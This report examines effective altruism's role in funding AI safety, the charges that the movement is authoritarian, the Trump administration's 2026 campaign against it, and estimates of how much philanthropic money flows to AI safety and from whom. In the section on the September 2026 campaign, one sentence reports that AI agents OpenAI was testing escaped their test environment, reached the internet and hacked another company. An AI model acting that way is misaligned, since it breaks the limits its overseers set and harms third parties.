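# Effective altruism, AI safety funding and the charge of authoritarianism

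## What is effective altruism, and how did it come to fund AI safety?

Effective altruism (EA) is a philosophy and a movement whose followers use evidence and calculation to decide how money and careers can do the most good. It began among philosophers at Oxford University around 2009. According to its own introductory essay, *Effective altruism in depth*, it has tens of thousands of participants in more than 70 countries. They work on many problems, including malaria, factory farming, pandemics and artificial intelligence. Donors from the movement paid for much of the early work on AI safety, which is research and policy work meant to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, especially catastrophes.

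Critics on the left, on the right and inside the movement say that this money gives a small group undue power over research, government and public opinion. Some call the policies it supports authoritarian. According to Yáñez-Richards, reporting for the Spanish news agency EFE, a memo that circulated in the White House in September 2026 attacked the movement as catastrophist and sectarian.

### The Oxford beginnings

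Much of the moral case for effective altruism comes from an essay that the Australian philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of nine million people in East Bengal. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) argued that anyone who can prevent something very bad, without giving up anything morally significant, ought to do so. Few people would dispute that someone who walks past a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if their clothes get muddy. The principle doesn't depend on how near the child is or whether other people could also help, so Singer concluded that a person in a rich country has the same kind of duty to a starving stranger ten thousand miles away. On this view, it is wrong not to give to famine relief, so giving no longer counts as generous.

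Singer assumed that relief organisations could help a refugee in Bengal almost as well as a donor could help someone on the same street. The founders of effective altruism agreed with him that people have a duty to help, but they examined that assumption. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, some charities help a hundred or even a thousand times as many people as others do with the same resources, so a donor who gives generously but carelessly may miss most of the good the gift could have done.

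Will MacAskill, a Scottish philosopher who had read Singer's essay at 18, founded Giving What We Can in Oxford in 2009 with the philosopher Toby Ord and Ord's wife, Bernadette Young. Its members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd started 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named for the rough length of a working life. To hire staff, the two groups needed a parent charity, which they had to name. In an email reproduced in Quillette's *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way* (2023), MacAskill complained that the current term was "do-gooder", "and it sucks". He recalls in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* that seventeen people voted in December 2011 and "Centre for Effective Altruism" won. The founders had intended the charity to be a legal shell with no public face, but within about two years the whole movement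 was called effective altruism.

### How effective altruists choose causes

Charities that do similar work are easier to compare than causes as different as malaria, pandemics and the treatment of farm animals. GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded in the United States in 2007, estimates that insecticide-treated bednets can save a child's life for about $5,500, while governments in rich countries typically spend more than $1 million to save one. To compare causes, effective altruists ask how large a problem is (scale, or importance), how little money and effort it already attracts (neglectedness), and how much good extra money could do (tractability).

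Lead poisoning is an easy case for effective altruism's method. Coefficient Giving (2025), the movement's main funder, attributes around a million deaths a year to it. Philanthropists were spending $10–15 million a year on it, less than 1% of what tuberculosis or malaria received. There was also evidence that action works. After a 2019 study found lead in Bangladeshi turmeric and the food safety authority stepped in, blood lead levels fell by roughly 30%.

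Effective altruists also favour neglected causes, because an extra dollar goes further where few others donate. They admit that this often leads them to problems that look obscure or exaggerated to everyone else, and AI safety in 2010 fitted that description well. But the movement is known for measuring results, and the risk of an AI catastrophe can't be measured directly. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that for goals of this kind its staff rely less on formal cost-effectiveness calculations and more on intermediate aims and their own judgement, and much of the dispute over the movement's power is about who makes those judgements.

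### Longtermism and existential risk

Many of the effective altruists who turned to AI did so as longtermists. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future, including the lives of people not yet born, is a key moral priority. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Longtermism* page also defines "strong" longtermism, which holds that this is *the* key moral priority. Plant, in *William MacAskill, What We Owe The Future*, summarises the book's argument as the claims that future people count, that there could be a great many of them, and that people today can make their lives better. If humanity keeps its present size and lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, future people will outnumber the living by ten thousand to one. It is doubtful whether anyone can help them, since very little of what people do now will predictably matter in ten thousand years.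 Preventing extinction is the obvious exception, so longtermists tend to focus on existential risk.

Nick Bostrom coined the term "existential risk". As a philosopher at Oxford, he applied it in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) to any risk that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth, or permanently and drastically reduce what that life might achieve. The term therefore covers more than extinction. LessWrong's entry *Existential risk* gives permanent global totalitarianism as an example, and *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) considers a world in which a stable global regime blocks technological change for good. So the people accused of authoritarianism themselves count permanent tyranny among the worst outcomes. Bostrom also argued that, because the future could hold so many lives, even a tiny reduction in existential risk has enormous expected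 value.

Bostrom initially ranked "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth among the ways humanity might come to a sudden end, behind the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off. His example was a machine that is given a math problem and turns the solar system into a calculator to solve it, killing the person who asked. Worrying about AI does not require longtermism, because someone who expects such machines within a couple of decades can fear for people who are alive now.

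### How AI entered the movement

The idea reached effective altruism largely through the rationalists, a community that discussed how to reason well on the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong. Rationalists often talked about probabilities and liked to follow an argument wherever it led. Their best-known writer was Eliezer Yudkowsky. He and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worked on the value alignment problem, which is that a very powerful AI system may not have goals that match human values. The rationalist and effective altruist communities overlapped before either took its present form. In *A Name for a Movement*, Jeff Kaufman traced the phrase "effective altruist" to a 2007 post by Yudkowsky, and in late 2010 LessWrong held a contest for the best article on efficient charity.

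Karnofsky's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016) gives the clearest account of how concern about AI risk moved from a blog into a foundation's budget. People from the rationalist circle told him about the risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, and he resisted for years. He could follow the basic logic, but hardly anyone with relevant credentials endorsed MIRI, and he inferred that the experts must have a strong rebuttal they had not bothered to write down. His best guess was that future AI would work as a tool that people consult, not as an agent that pursues its own goals. He was also put off because MIRI's staff thought they might build human-level AI themselves, well before anyone else. In 2012 he published his objections at length.

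He then looked for the experts' rebuttal but did not find it. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met people who worked in machine learning and gathered that most of their colleagues had no interest in the question, but also no concrete reasons to dismiss it. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), but it drew wide and often favourable attention. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a value alignment problem, and no researcher Karnofsky came across made the tool-versus-agent argument. Reports from the Future of Life Institute's conference in Puerto Rico in early 2015 settled the question for him. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) wrote that the subject belonged to no academic field, and that the attention it had received was "significantly (though not exclusively)"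 due to effective altruists.

Karnofsky had at first treated the lack of expert support for concerns about advanced AI as evidence against them, but he came to treat effective altruists as the nearest thing to experts. He recognised the weakness in this. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, the essay that announced the new priority, he conceded that he might be working in an "echo chamber". As a check, he and his colleagues asked 35 AI researchers outside their circle for a conversation, and 25 agreed. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But he could not learn very much from the exercise, because most of those researchers had spent little time on the subject and a few prominent ones whom he suspected of scepticism declined to talk.

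In that essay, Karnofsky made AI a major priority for 2016 at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker he then led. He estimated at least a 10% chance that the next 20 years would bring "transformative" AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. He considered the cause neglected because only a few organisations worked on it, most of them with ties to effective altruism. His biggest reservation had long been whether the problem was tractable. His answer was to build the field by funding fellowships, academic centres and research, so that more trained people would be available when needed, even if the early research came to nothing.

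Karnofsky did not ask for new laws. He thought government regulation of AI at that point would probably be useless or counterproductive. He also worried, much as the movement's critics do now, that anyone he paid to talk about the misuse of AI would have an incentive to stir up as much attention as possible.

One of them, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, argues in Techdirt's *Effective Altruism's Bait-and-Switch* that the movement never turned to AI, because AI was its real aim from the start and poverty was a way to attract people. She cites old forum posts. In 2011 a pseudonymous organiser advised the Oxford careers project to talk about "lives saved" in public and let "hardcore members" hear about existential risk. MacAskill wrote in 2012 that, for anyone who takes the arguments seriously, existential risk dwarfs global poverty. In 2013 Yudkowsky valued the rest of effective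 altruism mainly for drawing people into "the actual plot". These posts show that several influential people ranked AI above poverty very early, and that some of them wanted to keep quiet about it. They don't show that the founders planned to deceive donors. Yudkowsky ran none of the Oxford groups. MacAskill was writing on an open forum, and he added in the same comment that saving a life in the developing world was still a good thing to do. The man who would later direct the largest source of funding was then publishing his case against MIRI.

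The movement's giving does not fit her account well either. Most of its early giving went to global health. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. He has an interest in saying so, but grant figures support him at least in part. GiveWell reports that Coefficient Giving set aside $175 million for GiveWell's recommendations in 2026 alone.

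### The donors and their organisations

The money behind Karnofsky's decision came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and of the software company Asana, and his wife, Cari Tuna, whose foundation is Good Ventures. Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell and became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). But for most of its history it worked mainly as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025). It changed its name to Coefficient Giving in November 2025, partly because it had begun to advise other wealthy donors as well. By then it had helped Moskovitz and Tuna give away more than $4 billion across all causes. Karnofsky now works at the AI company Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife.

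Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped develop Skype, is the other frequently mentioned individual donor. Much of his giving goes through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants to organisations that work on existential risk. In 2014 he co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is led by the physicist Max Tegmark and often issues open letters about AI. Elon Musk provided most of the money for the institute's first grant programme, in 2015, and Open Philanthropy co-funded it.

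"The funding network" refers to the donors, grantmakers and grant recipients in AI safety that critics link to effective altruism. The term does not imply that they act together or share a philosophy. Many people in AI safety are not effective altruists. Plenty of them came from academic computer science, and Karnofsky noted that many strong academics applied to the 2015 programme. A researcher can take a grant from Coefficient Giving without holding any view about people in the far future. Others have moved away from effective altruism. AFP describes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as a key figure in the movement's early days who now keeps his distance from it.

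### The collapse of FTX

For a time the movement's most famous donor was Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He had taken MacAskill's advice to "earn to give", which means making as much money as possible in order to donate it. FTX collapsed in November 2022. A year later a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts over the theft of about $10 billion from customers and investors, and in March 2024 a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

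Effective altruism had grown steadily until then, and the scandal damaged it badly. Part of the harm was guilt by association with a man who had been its public face. The case also strengthened an old suspicion that people who calculate how to do good will excuse fraud if they expect the benefits to outweigh the harm, and Techdirt draws that lesson from it. *Effective altruism in depth* now explicitly rejects the idea that the ends justify the means. Robinson told AFP in November 2026 that the movement was "on an up right now" after several difficult years, citing attendance at its New York conference the month before.

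## Who calls the movement authoritarian, and what do they mean by it?

Critics who call effective altruism authoritarian mean different things by it. Some mean coercive state power, such as an AI regulator with wide powers and weak checks. Others object that a few private donors can shape research and policy, and nobody can vote them out. Still others fear rule by self-appointed experts who think they have calculated what is right and are therefore entitled to decide for everyone else. Evidence for one charge does little to prove another. For example, a billionaire can fund a great deal of research without wanting a police state.

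Few critics say which of these they mean, and many write about elites, technocrats, cults and cartels without using the word "authoritarian".

### The critics and their charges

Libertarians worry most about state power. When Neil Chilson wrote in Reason in 2024 about "the authoritarian side of effective altruism", he was referring to draft AI laws. Technology investors also dislike regulation, but the most prominent of them in this dispute, David Sacks, criticizes the money behind it. Sacks is a venture capitalist who served as President Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency. According to *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), he believes that a network of effective altruist billionaires has spent $1 billion turning Americans against AI.

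AI ethics scholars, who study the harm that AI does to people now, object mainly to private influence. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres, for instance, argue that effective altruism and related ideologies popular with rich technologists have steered AI research. Journalists have made a similar case. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism, where the far future counts a lot more* (2022) describes the movement as a conservative project that leaves decisions to "a small set of technocrats". It opens with Carrick Flynn, a former researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute who ran for Congress in Oregon with $11 million in support from a political action committee that Sam Bankman-Fried had set up. Flynn had voted in only two of the past 30 elections, and one constituent called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". Voters were able to limit the money's influence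 by rejecting him in the primary, but they have no vote on research grants.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how effective altruists justify their giving. This supports part of the complaint about expert rule, because it concerns why the movement claims to know best, but donors who make that claim still control only their own money.

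Critics on the left were slow to take the movement seriously. *Against ‘Effective Altruism’*, an essay in the journal Radical Philosophy, describes how activists grumbled about the movement and mocked it for years, though many did not seriously challenge it. The New Republic was much harsher in October 2026, accusing effective altruists of deferring to "a chosen elite" and of justifying the concentration of power and wealth. The magazine gives the example of a programme that helps former prisoners into work, which might cost $10,000 a week, and estimates that the same money spent on bednets could save as many as eight lives. It argues that a strict effective altruist would then have to call the jobs programme immoral, and that people who reason like this come to believe that there is one correct way to live and that they have found it. At GiveWell's estimate of about $5,500 per life, the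 money would save about two lives, which weakens the example but does not refute the argument.

Nationalists accuse effective altruists of divided loyalty. The Dossier's *What Is Effective Altruism—and Why Is It Awful?* calls the movement a "secular cult" whose leaders appointed themselves masters of "utility" and put it above family, God and country. Compact, a magazine sympathetic to that view, objects that effective altruists treat a parent's special love for a daughter as a defect left over from evolution. Yáñez-Richards reports that Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the defence contractor Palantir, has compared concern about AI safety to Marxism-Leninism. Sankar's comparison is about expert rule, but much of the other criticism concerns what people owe to those close to them, and someone could be wrong about that without having power over anybody.

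Critics inside the movement rarely call it authoritarian. Brian Berkey, a philosopher who joined early, told 34th Street (2026), a student magazine at the University of Pennsylvania, that from a longtermist perspective global poverty becomes "a rounding error" next to human extinction. He felt the movement had drifted away from him, but his complaint was about its priorities. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who also worked on existential risk, came closer to the charge in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field relied on a moral outlook few people share, and that its ideas could be used to justify dangerous measures.

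### The administration's campaign of September 2026

The US government took up the subject during an argument about whether to slow AI down. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped from their test environment, reached the internet and hacked another company. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, three days after an employee, Jacob Coxon, resigned from the company with a public warning. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk broadly agreed with Amodei.

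Trump did not, but on Monday 14 September he told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that robots would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax". *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that the Pentagon posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X the same day. The slogan was superimposed on a picture of Trump saluting, beneath a promise that America would keep dominating AI. About five hours later the same account, @DoWCTO, shared a Fox News clip in which Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". The posts' ID numbers, in which X encodes the time of posting, show that both went up on 14 September, Washington time. It was already the 15th in Melbourne, where Peter Singer was writing when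 he gave that date for the interview.

In another post, the Pentagon declared that the frontier of AI did not belong to the doomers. Gold (2026), in *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, reported on 17 September that the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. By early October Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon and uses the title secretary of war, had called the philosophy "defective altruism". *Effective altruism is this century's biggest idea*, a leader from The Economist reprinted in Hindustan Times, includes the phrase and a Pentagon pledge that the United States would "NEVER" be an effective altruist country.

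The memo began to circulate in the White House in the week of 21 September. Curi and Caputo (2026) revealed it on Axios on the 24th, in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who did not work in the White House, although AFP calls it a White House memo. Its title presented it as opposition research, which is material that campaigns collect against a rival. The author accused effective altruists of having "built the AI-doom pipeline" and of putting foreigners before citizens, "shrimp over families" and possible machine minds before Americans. Under the heading "The Anthropic knot", he or she described the links between Amodei, his sister Daniela and her husband, Holden Karnofsky, who used to lead Open Philanthropy.

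Those links are real, and Karnofsky's part in the movement's turn to AI is well documented. The rest of the argument is weaker. The author brought in abortion, veganism and civil rights for "digital minds" but, as Curi and Caputo point out, did not tie any of these directly to Amodei. Both Amodeis have denied being effective altruists, and Anthropic has tried to distance itself from the movement. Those denials don't settle much, because a person can drop a label and keep the ideas and the friends. But a family tie and a shared worry about AI don't show that the movement directs the company.

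Hardly any of this criticism is a charge of authoritarianism in the sense of state coercion. Administration officials mostly argued that fear of AI would let China win the race to develop it, and the memo's author attacked the movement as foreign to ordinary American values. Sacks made the argument about power. He calls the organisations linked to effective altruism the "Doomer Industrial Complex", a phrase he used in a post on X in November 2025 and that spread widely in September 2026. In the 2025 post he drew on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the researcher behind the "bait-and-switch" charge, who traced more than $1 billion in spending on existential risk from AI to a few donors, with Open Philanthropy by far the largest. She concluded that the resulting "ecosystem" of hundreds of groups was top-down, not a grassroots movement.

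Sacks went further than she had. He cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms, and he blamed "propaganda money" for the gap. The poll can't show that donors caused the gap, because the two countries also differ in their media, politics and recent economic history, and Americans have reasons to dislike AI that don't come from donors. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, while the billionaires talk about extinction.

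### The earlier dispute with Anthropic

By the time of the slogan, the administration had been at odds with Anthropic for more than a year. In 2025 the company opposed a bill that would have overridden state AI laws, and it barred some uses of its models by law enforcement. In January 2026 Hegseth complained about AI models that "won't allow you to fight wars". *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with his thinking who said he meant Anthropic's models.

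The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the military fights. Anthropic insisted on excluding the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human. The company said in a statement, reproduced in Flux's *The Hegsethian jihad against Anthropic*, that neither use had ever been in its contracts. The government can already buy detailed records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble those scattered records into a full picture of anyone's life. Anthropic considered its models too unreliable to run autonomous weapons.

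In late February Hegseth gave Anthropic until the end of the week to drop its limits or lose a $200 million contract. It refused. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and in March the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk". That label can shut a company out of business with other government contractors, and officials had previously applied it only to foreign firms, according to The Contrarian's *Trump and Hegseth Want AI Without Rules*. Yet in June Novak (2026) reported in *It Sure Seems Like Pete Hegseth Is Losing His War Against Anthropic* that the National Security Agency was using the company's Mythos model for offensive cyber operations, with about half a dozen Anthropic engineers on site. In late August a federal judge ruled for Anthropic and against Hegseth and his department, and the slogan appeared within about three weeks.

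The nationalist outlet The Dossier blamed effective altruism for the dispute long before the Pentagon did. Its March article, *The Pentagon, Anthropic, and The Battle For AI Control*, argued that people who believe they can calculate the correct moral position come to think they may override constitutional processes. This is the clearest form of the charge of expert rule, but it fits the case badly, because Anthropic set terms for its own product and the Pentagon was free to buy from competitors, as it did from Google and Musk's company xAI. The article also points out that Anthropic had just loosened its main safety policy because of commercial competition, and had taken investment from Qatar. Both facts are awkward for the company, but they also weaken the theory that philosophers run it, since a firm governed by a doctrine would presumably not have relaxed its safety policy to keep up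 with competitors.

The dispute explains the memo's target better than its timing. The memo was about Amodei, even though OpenAI's agents had carried out the hack the company disclosed in July, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk had all supported a slowdown. Curi and Caputo's sources told them that Trump's allies found Amodei an easy foil because of his politics and his focus on safety. Months earlier, officials had advised against a meeting with the president because "Dario's a little too weird". The timing has more to do with the call for a slowdown. Trump saw the warnings as a threat to growth and the stock market, and claimed that a conspiracy against data centres was helping China. The midterm elections were also only weeks away.

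### The replies

Singer published the first long reply, *Trump's Misguided War Against Effective Altruism*, in Project Syndicate on 13 October (in Spanish, *La guerra equivocada de Trump contra el altruismo eficaz*). He had at first taken the Pentagon's slogan for satire. He mainly argued that the administration had mistaken one part of the movement for the whole. In a 2024 survey of about 1,850 people who identified with effective altruism, 61% would have put the movement's resources into relieving the present suffering of humans and animals, while 35% preferred long-term causes, which then included AI safety. He acknowledged that concern about AI had grown a great deal since. He also objected that the memo's author had dug up Singer's most controversial views on unrelated ethical questions without showing that they had influenced anyone in the movement.

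Singer is an awkward target for a campaign against doomers, because he has often complained that some effective altruists pay too much attention to extinction from AI. But he now thinks that controlling AI has become urgent, and he is alarmed that Trump has made it a partisan issue, as Trump did with climate change. Jamil (2026) published a second reply, *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it*, in Singer's newsletter on 20 October. It contrasts the 340,000 lives that donations through GiveWell should save with the deaths that followed the administration's cuts to foreign aid. It also cites a poll in which more than two-thirds of Americans were concerned about the pace of AI development. In December, Singer said in AP's *Peter Singer, a champion of effective altruism, brings his giving movement* that the idea of a movement "all about AI safety" was "a complete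 mischaracterization".

These are good answers to the memo, but they don't address the complaint about private influence. The survey records what ordinary supporters would do with the movement's resources, but they don't control most of those resources. Public opinion supports Singer more strongly, because if most Americans want AI to slow down, effective altruists are not forcing a fringe view on the country. Sacks would say that effective altruists' money created that majority, but he would need much better evidence than a comparison with China.

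Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism was less combative. He told AFP that the movement's ideas are "just strange enough" for people to misinterpret them in good faith, and he saw the attention as a chance to explain them better. His organisation supports the movement without directing it. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads Giving What We Can, thinks it is good that effective altruism has no leader, although this means that sometimes "the story doesn't get told". The lack of a leader makes labels like the Daily Caller's "AI Doomsday Cartel" look silly, but it doesn't make the movement more accountable, because outsiders have nobody to hold responsible for it.

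The main funder had replied to Sacks in November 2025, when it was still called Open Philanthropy. A spokesperson told Roytburg that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum agreed, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage the risks. The spokesperson defended the purpose of the grants but did not address whether so much of the money should come from one source. Adelstein defended the funders more bluntly, saying that the agreement of some rich people that AI is dangerous is no argument against its being dangerous.

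### A government against a philosophy

A post on X has no legal force, and officials are entitled to criticise ideas they think harmful, but the same officials also award contracts, open investigations and decide who counts as a security risk. Calvert (2026), in *Anthropic’s Win Exposes the Dangers of Hollow National Security Claims*, objected to officials who make flimsy national security claims against a business and then berate it on social media. He was writing about a single company for the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank. His objection applies at least as strongly to attacks on a philosophy that tens of thousands of people hold in some version, many of whom have never done anything more political than pay for bednets.

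The clearest official action against anyone linked to the movement came before the slogan, when Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Those measures grew out of a contract dispute, and a court has since ruled against the Pentagon. They were plainly coercive uses of state power against a company that had refused to help with mass surveillance.

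A separate development shows why people might fear worse. *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech*, from the free-speech organisation FIRE, describes an IRS task force working under a presidential memo on political violence. The memo lists "anti-Americanism" as a warning sign. By November 2026 the task force had at least four criminal investigations under way and had referred tax-exempt groups for audit. FIRE does not connect any of this with effective altruism, and the targets' names are not public. But the Pentagon had just presented effective altruism as the opposite of Americanism, and most organisations in the funding network are tax-exempt.

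### Where left and right agree, and where they can't both be right

Critics on the left and right both object to unaccountable money. The New Republic, a left-wing magazine, and Sacks, a Trump adviser, both name Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried and describe wealthy donors who pay to have their own view of the future heard. Some Democrats dislike the movement too. One Democratic donor with a stake in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that effective altruists' beliefs are "crazy" and "dangerous".

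Critics disagree about whose side the movement is on, and each camp tends to associate effective altruists with its opponents. Anthropic has a reputation in the White House and among its allies as a company full of Biden-era liberals. New Humanist's *A dangerous calculation*, by contrast, introduces effective altruism and longtermism through Musk and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who backed Trump in 2024. Futrelle (2026) wrote in *What's the Matter With Effective Altruism?*, published in The Nation, that the movement's excesses were far worse than the doomerism Trump complained of.

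The critics also disagree about what the money is for. The New Republic says effective altruism is extremely useful to the ultrarich because it lets them treat the pursuit of wealth and power as a step towards a better world. The administration fears that the movement will stifle a profitable industry. Each can point to real grants and people. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and people with ties to the movement helped to found Anthropic. Other groups in the funding network, however, campaign for strict regulation or a pause.

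The strong versions of the two claims, that the money exists to enrich the AI companies and that it exists to shut them down, contradict each other. The weaker versions are compatible, because organisations in the network want different things, and because people who start an AI company to make AI safer may speed up AI development by adding a competitor.

The critics don't agree on how much money there is, either. Weiss-Blatt put the total at more than $1 billion over the years. Compact counts $1.25 billion from six grantmakers in 2025 alone. The Bull Moose Project, an "America First" advocacy group, put it at $5.9 billion over six years, according to the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA*, but that figure includes money for left-of-centre political causes.

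## How much money is there, and who decides where it goes?

Philanthropists gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025, and about 70% of it passed through Coefficient Giving. Nobody keeps an official count. The fullest recent estimate is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a list that a small grantmaking platform compiles from public grant databases, job adverts and private messages. Many of its figures are best guesses. These are its numbers as of 1 November 2026:

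| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409M | $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M |
| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15M | $40M |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10M | $20M |
| Future of Life Institute | $7M | no figure |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100M |
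| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45M |
| Four smaller funders | $7M | $33M |

The 2025 column adds up to about $573 million. The 2026 column adds up to about $1.85 billion, more than three times as much, but it consists largely of targets and estimates.

### What the figures cover

Coefficient's $409 million consists of 189 grants worth $324 million listed under its AI fund and 43 worth $85 million listed under a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. If none of the broader fund's money counted as AI safety, Coefficient's share of the 2025 total would drop to two-thirds. But the public database leaves out some very large grants. Manifund found no entry for the $160 million that Coefficient announced in July 2026 for an organisation called Resolution, or for more than $70 million over two years to the safety group Redwood Research. By 1 November the two funds listed only $287 million for 2026,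 and adding the known missing grants would bring that to a little over $525 million. Coefficient plans to allocate $1 billion to catastrophic risks this year.

Some of Coefficient's money comes from donors other than Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, including more than $200 million from donors other than the couple's foundation, Good Ventures. If the AI grants had the same mix of donors, Moskovitz and Tuna provided a little under 60% of all philanthropic money for AI safety that year. The true share is probably higher, because much of the outside money was for other causes. Coefficient told the AI news site Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing over the last few years (*Anthropic employees say they'll give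 away billions. Where will it go?*). The article discloses that Coefficient is Transformer's main funder.

Totals for earlier years are less certain. Longterm Wiki cites an estimate that Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety up to 2024, or 12% of the $2.8 billion it had given away. If that estimate used roughly the same categories as Manifund, the organisation gave more to AI safety in 2025 than in all previous years combined. AI's share of its giving also rose, to around 40% in 2025. Coefficient is expanding its support for other causes too, and in July 2026 it raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

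The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised about $216 million in gifts and grants since 2019, including $41 million in 2024 and $35 million in 2025. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* assigned each of the 89 organisations that the fund recommended in 2025 to one or two causes, based on their websites, and found that 86% of that year's money went to AI and 7% to biological risks.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give, so its totals count other people's money. Longterm Wiki's *Longview Philanthropy* credits it with directing more than $140 million since 2018, at least $89 million of it to AI risk. Forecasts of its yearly total are unreliable. In August 2026 the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expected $350 million from Longview that year. It got that figure by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website. By November the *Bulletin* had cut its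 estimate to $200 million, a target Longview had once posted on its site but had since removed. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* explains that Longview sends the reports on its private funds to donors but does not publish them, so outsiders can't check much of this.

The Future of Life Institute is a small grantmaker by comparison. It made eight grants totaling $7.08 million in 2025, and the largest was $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment.

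The FTX Future Fund, Sam Bankman-Fried's grant programme, existed too briefly to add much to the totals, although a very large figure often appears next to its name. In December 2022 the New York Times found that Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had put more than $530 million into over 70 AI companies, laboratories, think tanks and researchers. According to the article, which appeared in The Seattle Times as *How the collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's crypto empire has disrupted AI*, that total includes investments as well as grants, and at least $500 million of it bought a stake in Anthropic, leaving roughly $30 million for all the other recipients.

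### How critics reach their totals

Nirit Weiss-Blatt's best-known figure, from 2023, is that effective altruists had funded the field with "half a billion dollars", and public records roughly support it. Open Philanthropy's $336 million up to 2024, about $100 million from SFF (86% of its total for those years, the share that goes to AI) and $30 million from FTX add up to about $466 million. Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund, an effective altruist fund that gave away $5–6 million a year, would bring the sum to about half a billion by the end of 2024. On this narrow count her figure was about a year early, but a slightly broader definition of the field would account for the difference. Her later total of more than $1 billion also looks reasonable once 2025 is included. Both totals look smaller when spread over the better part of a decade.

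The $1.25 billion that Compact attributes to six grantmakers in 2025 is a poor measure of AI funding. William Thibeau, who wrote the article and directs a military programme at the Claremont Institute, a conservative think tank, does not name the six or explain how he counted. The sum is more than double what all the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety that year, so it can't be AI money alone. If it includes the $1 billion that Coefficient spent on all causes, the other five account for only $250 million. Thibeau doesn't claim that all the money was for AI, but readers are unlikely to realise that part of it paid for malaria nets, since he goes on to ask Congress to treat "the philanthropic apparatus of frontier AI" as a concentration of unaccountable power.

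Double counting also inflates totals. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, SFF and Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology among the main supporters of FAR.AI, an AI safety laboratory. Open Philanthropy provided most of the Georgetown centre's funding, so adding the grants it received to the grants it made may count some dollars twice. Similarly, Coefficient gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has since made more than 1,200 small grants. Manifund's list also includes some double counting, though its compilers think this makes little difference to the overall picture.

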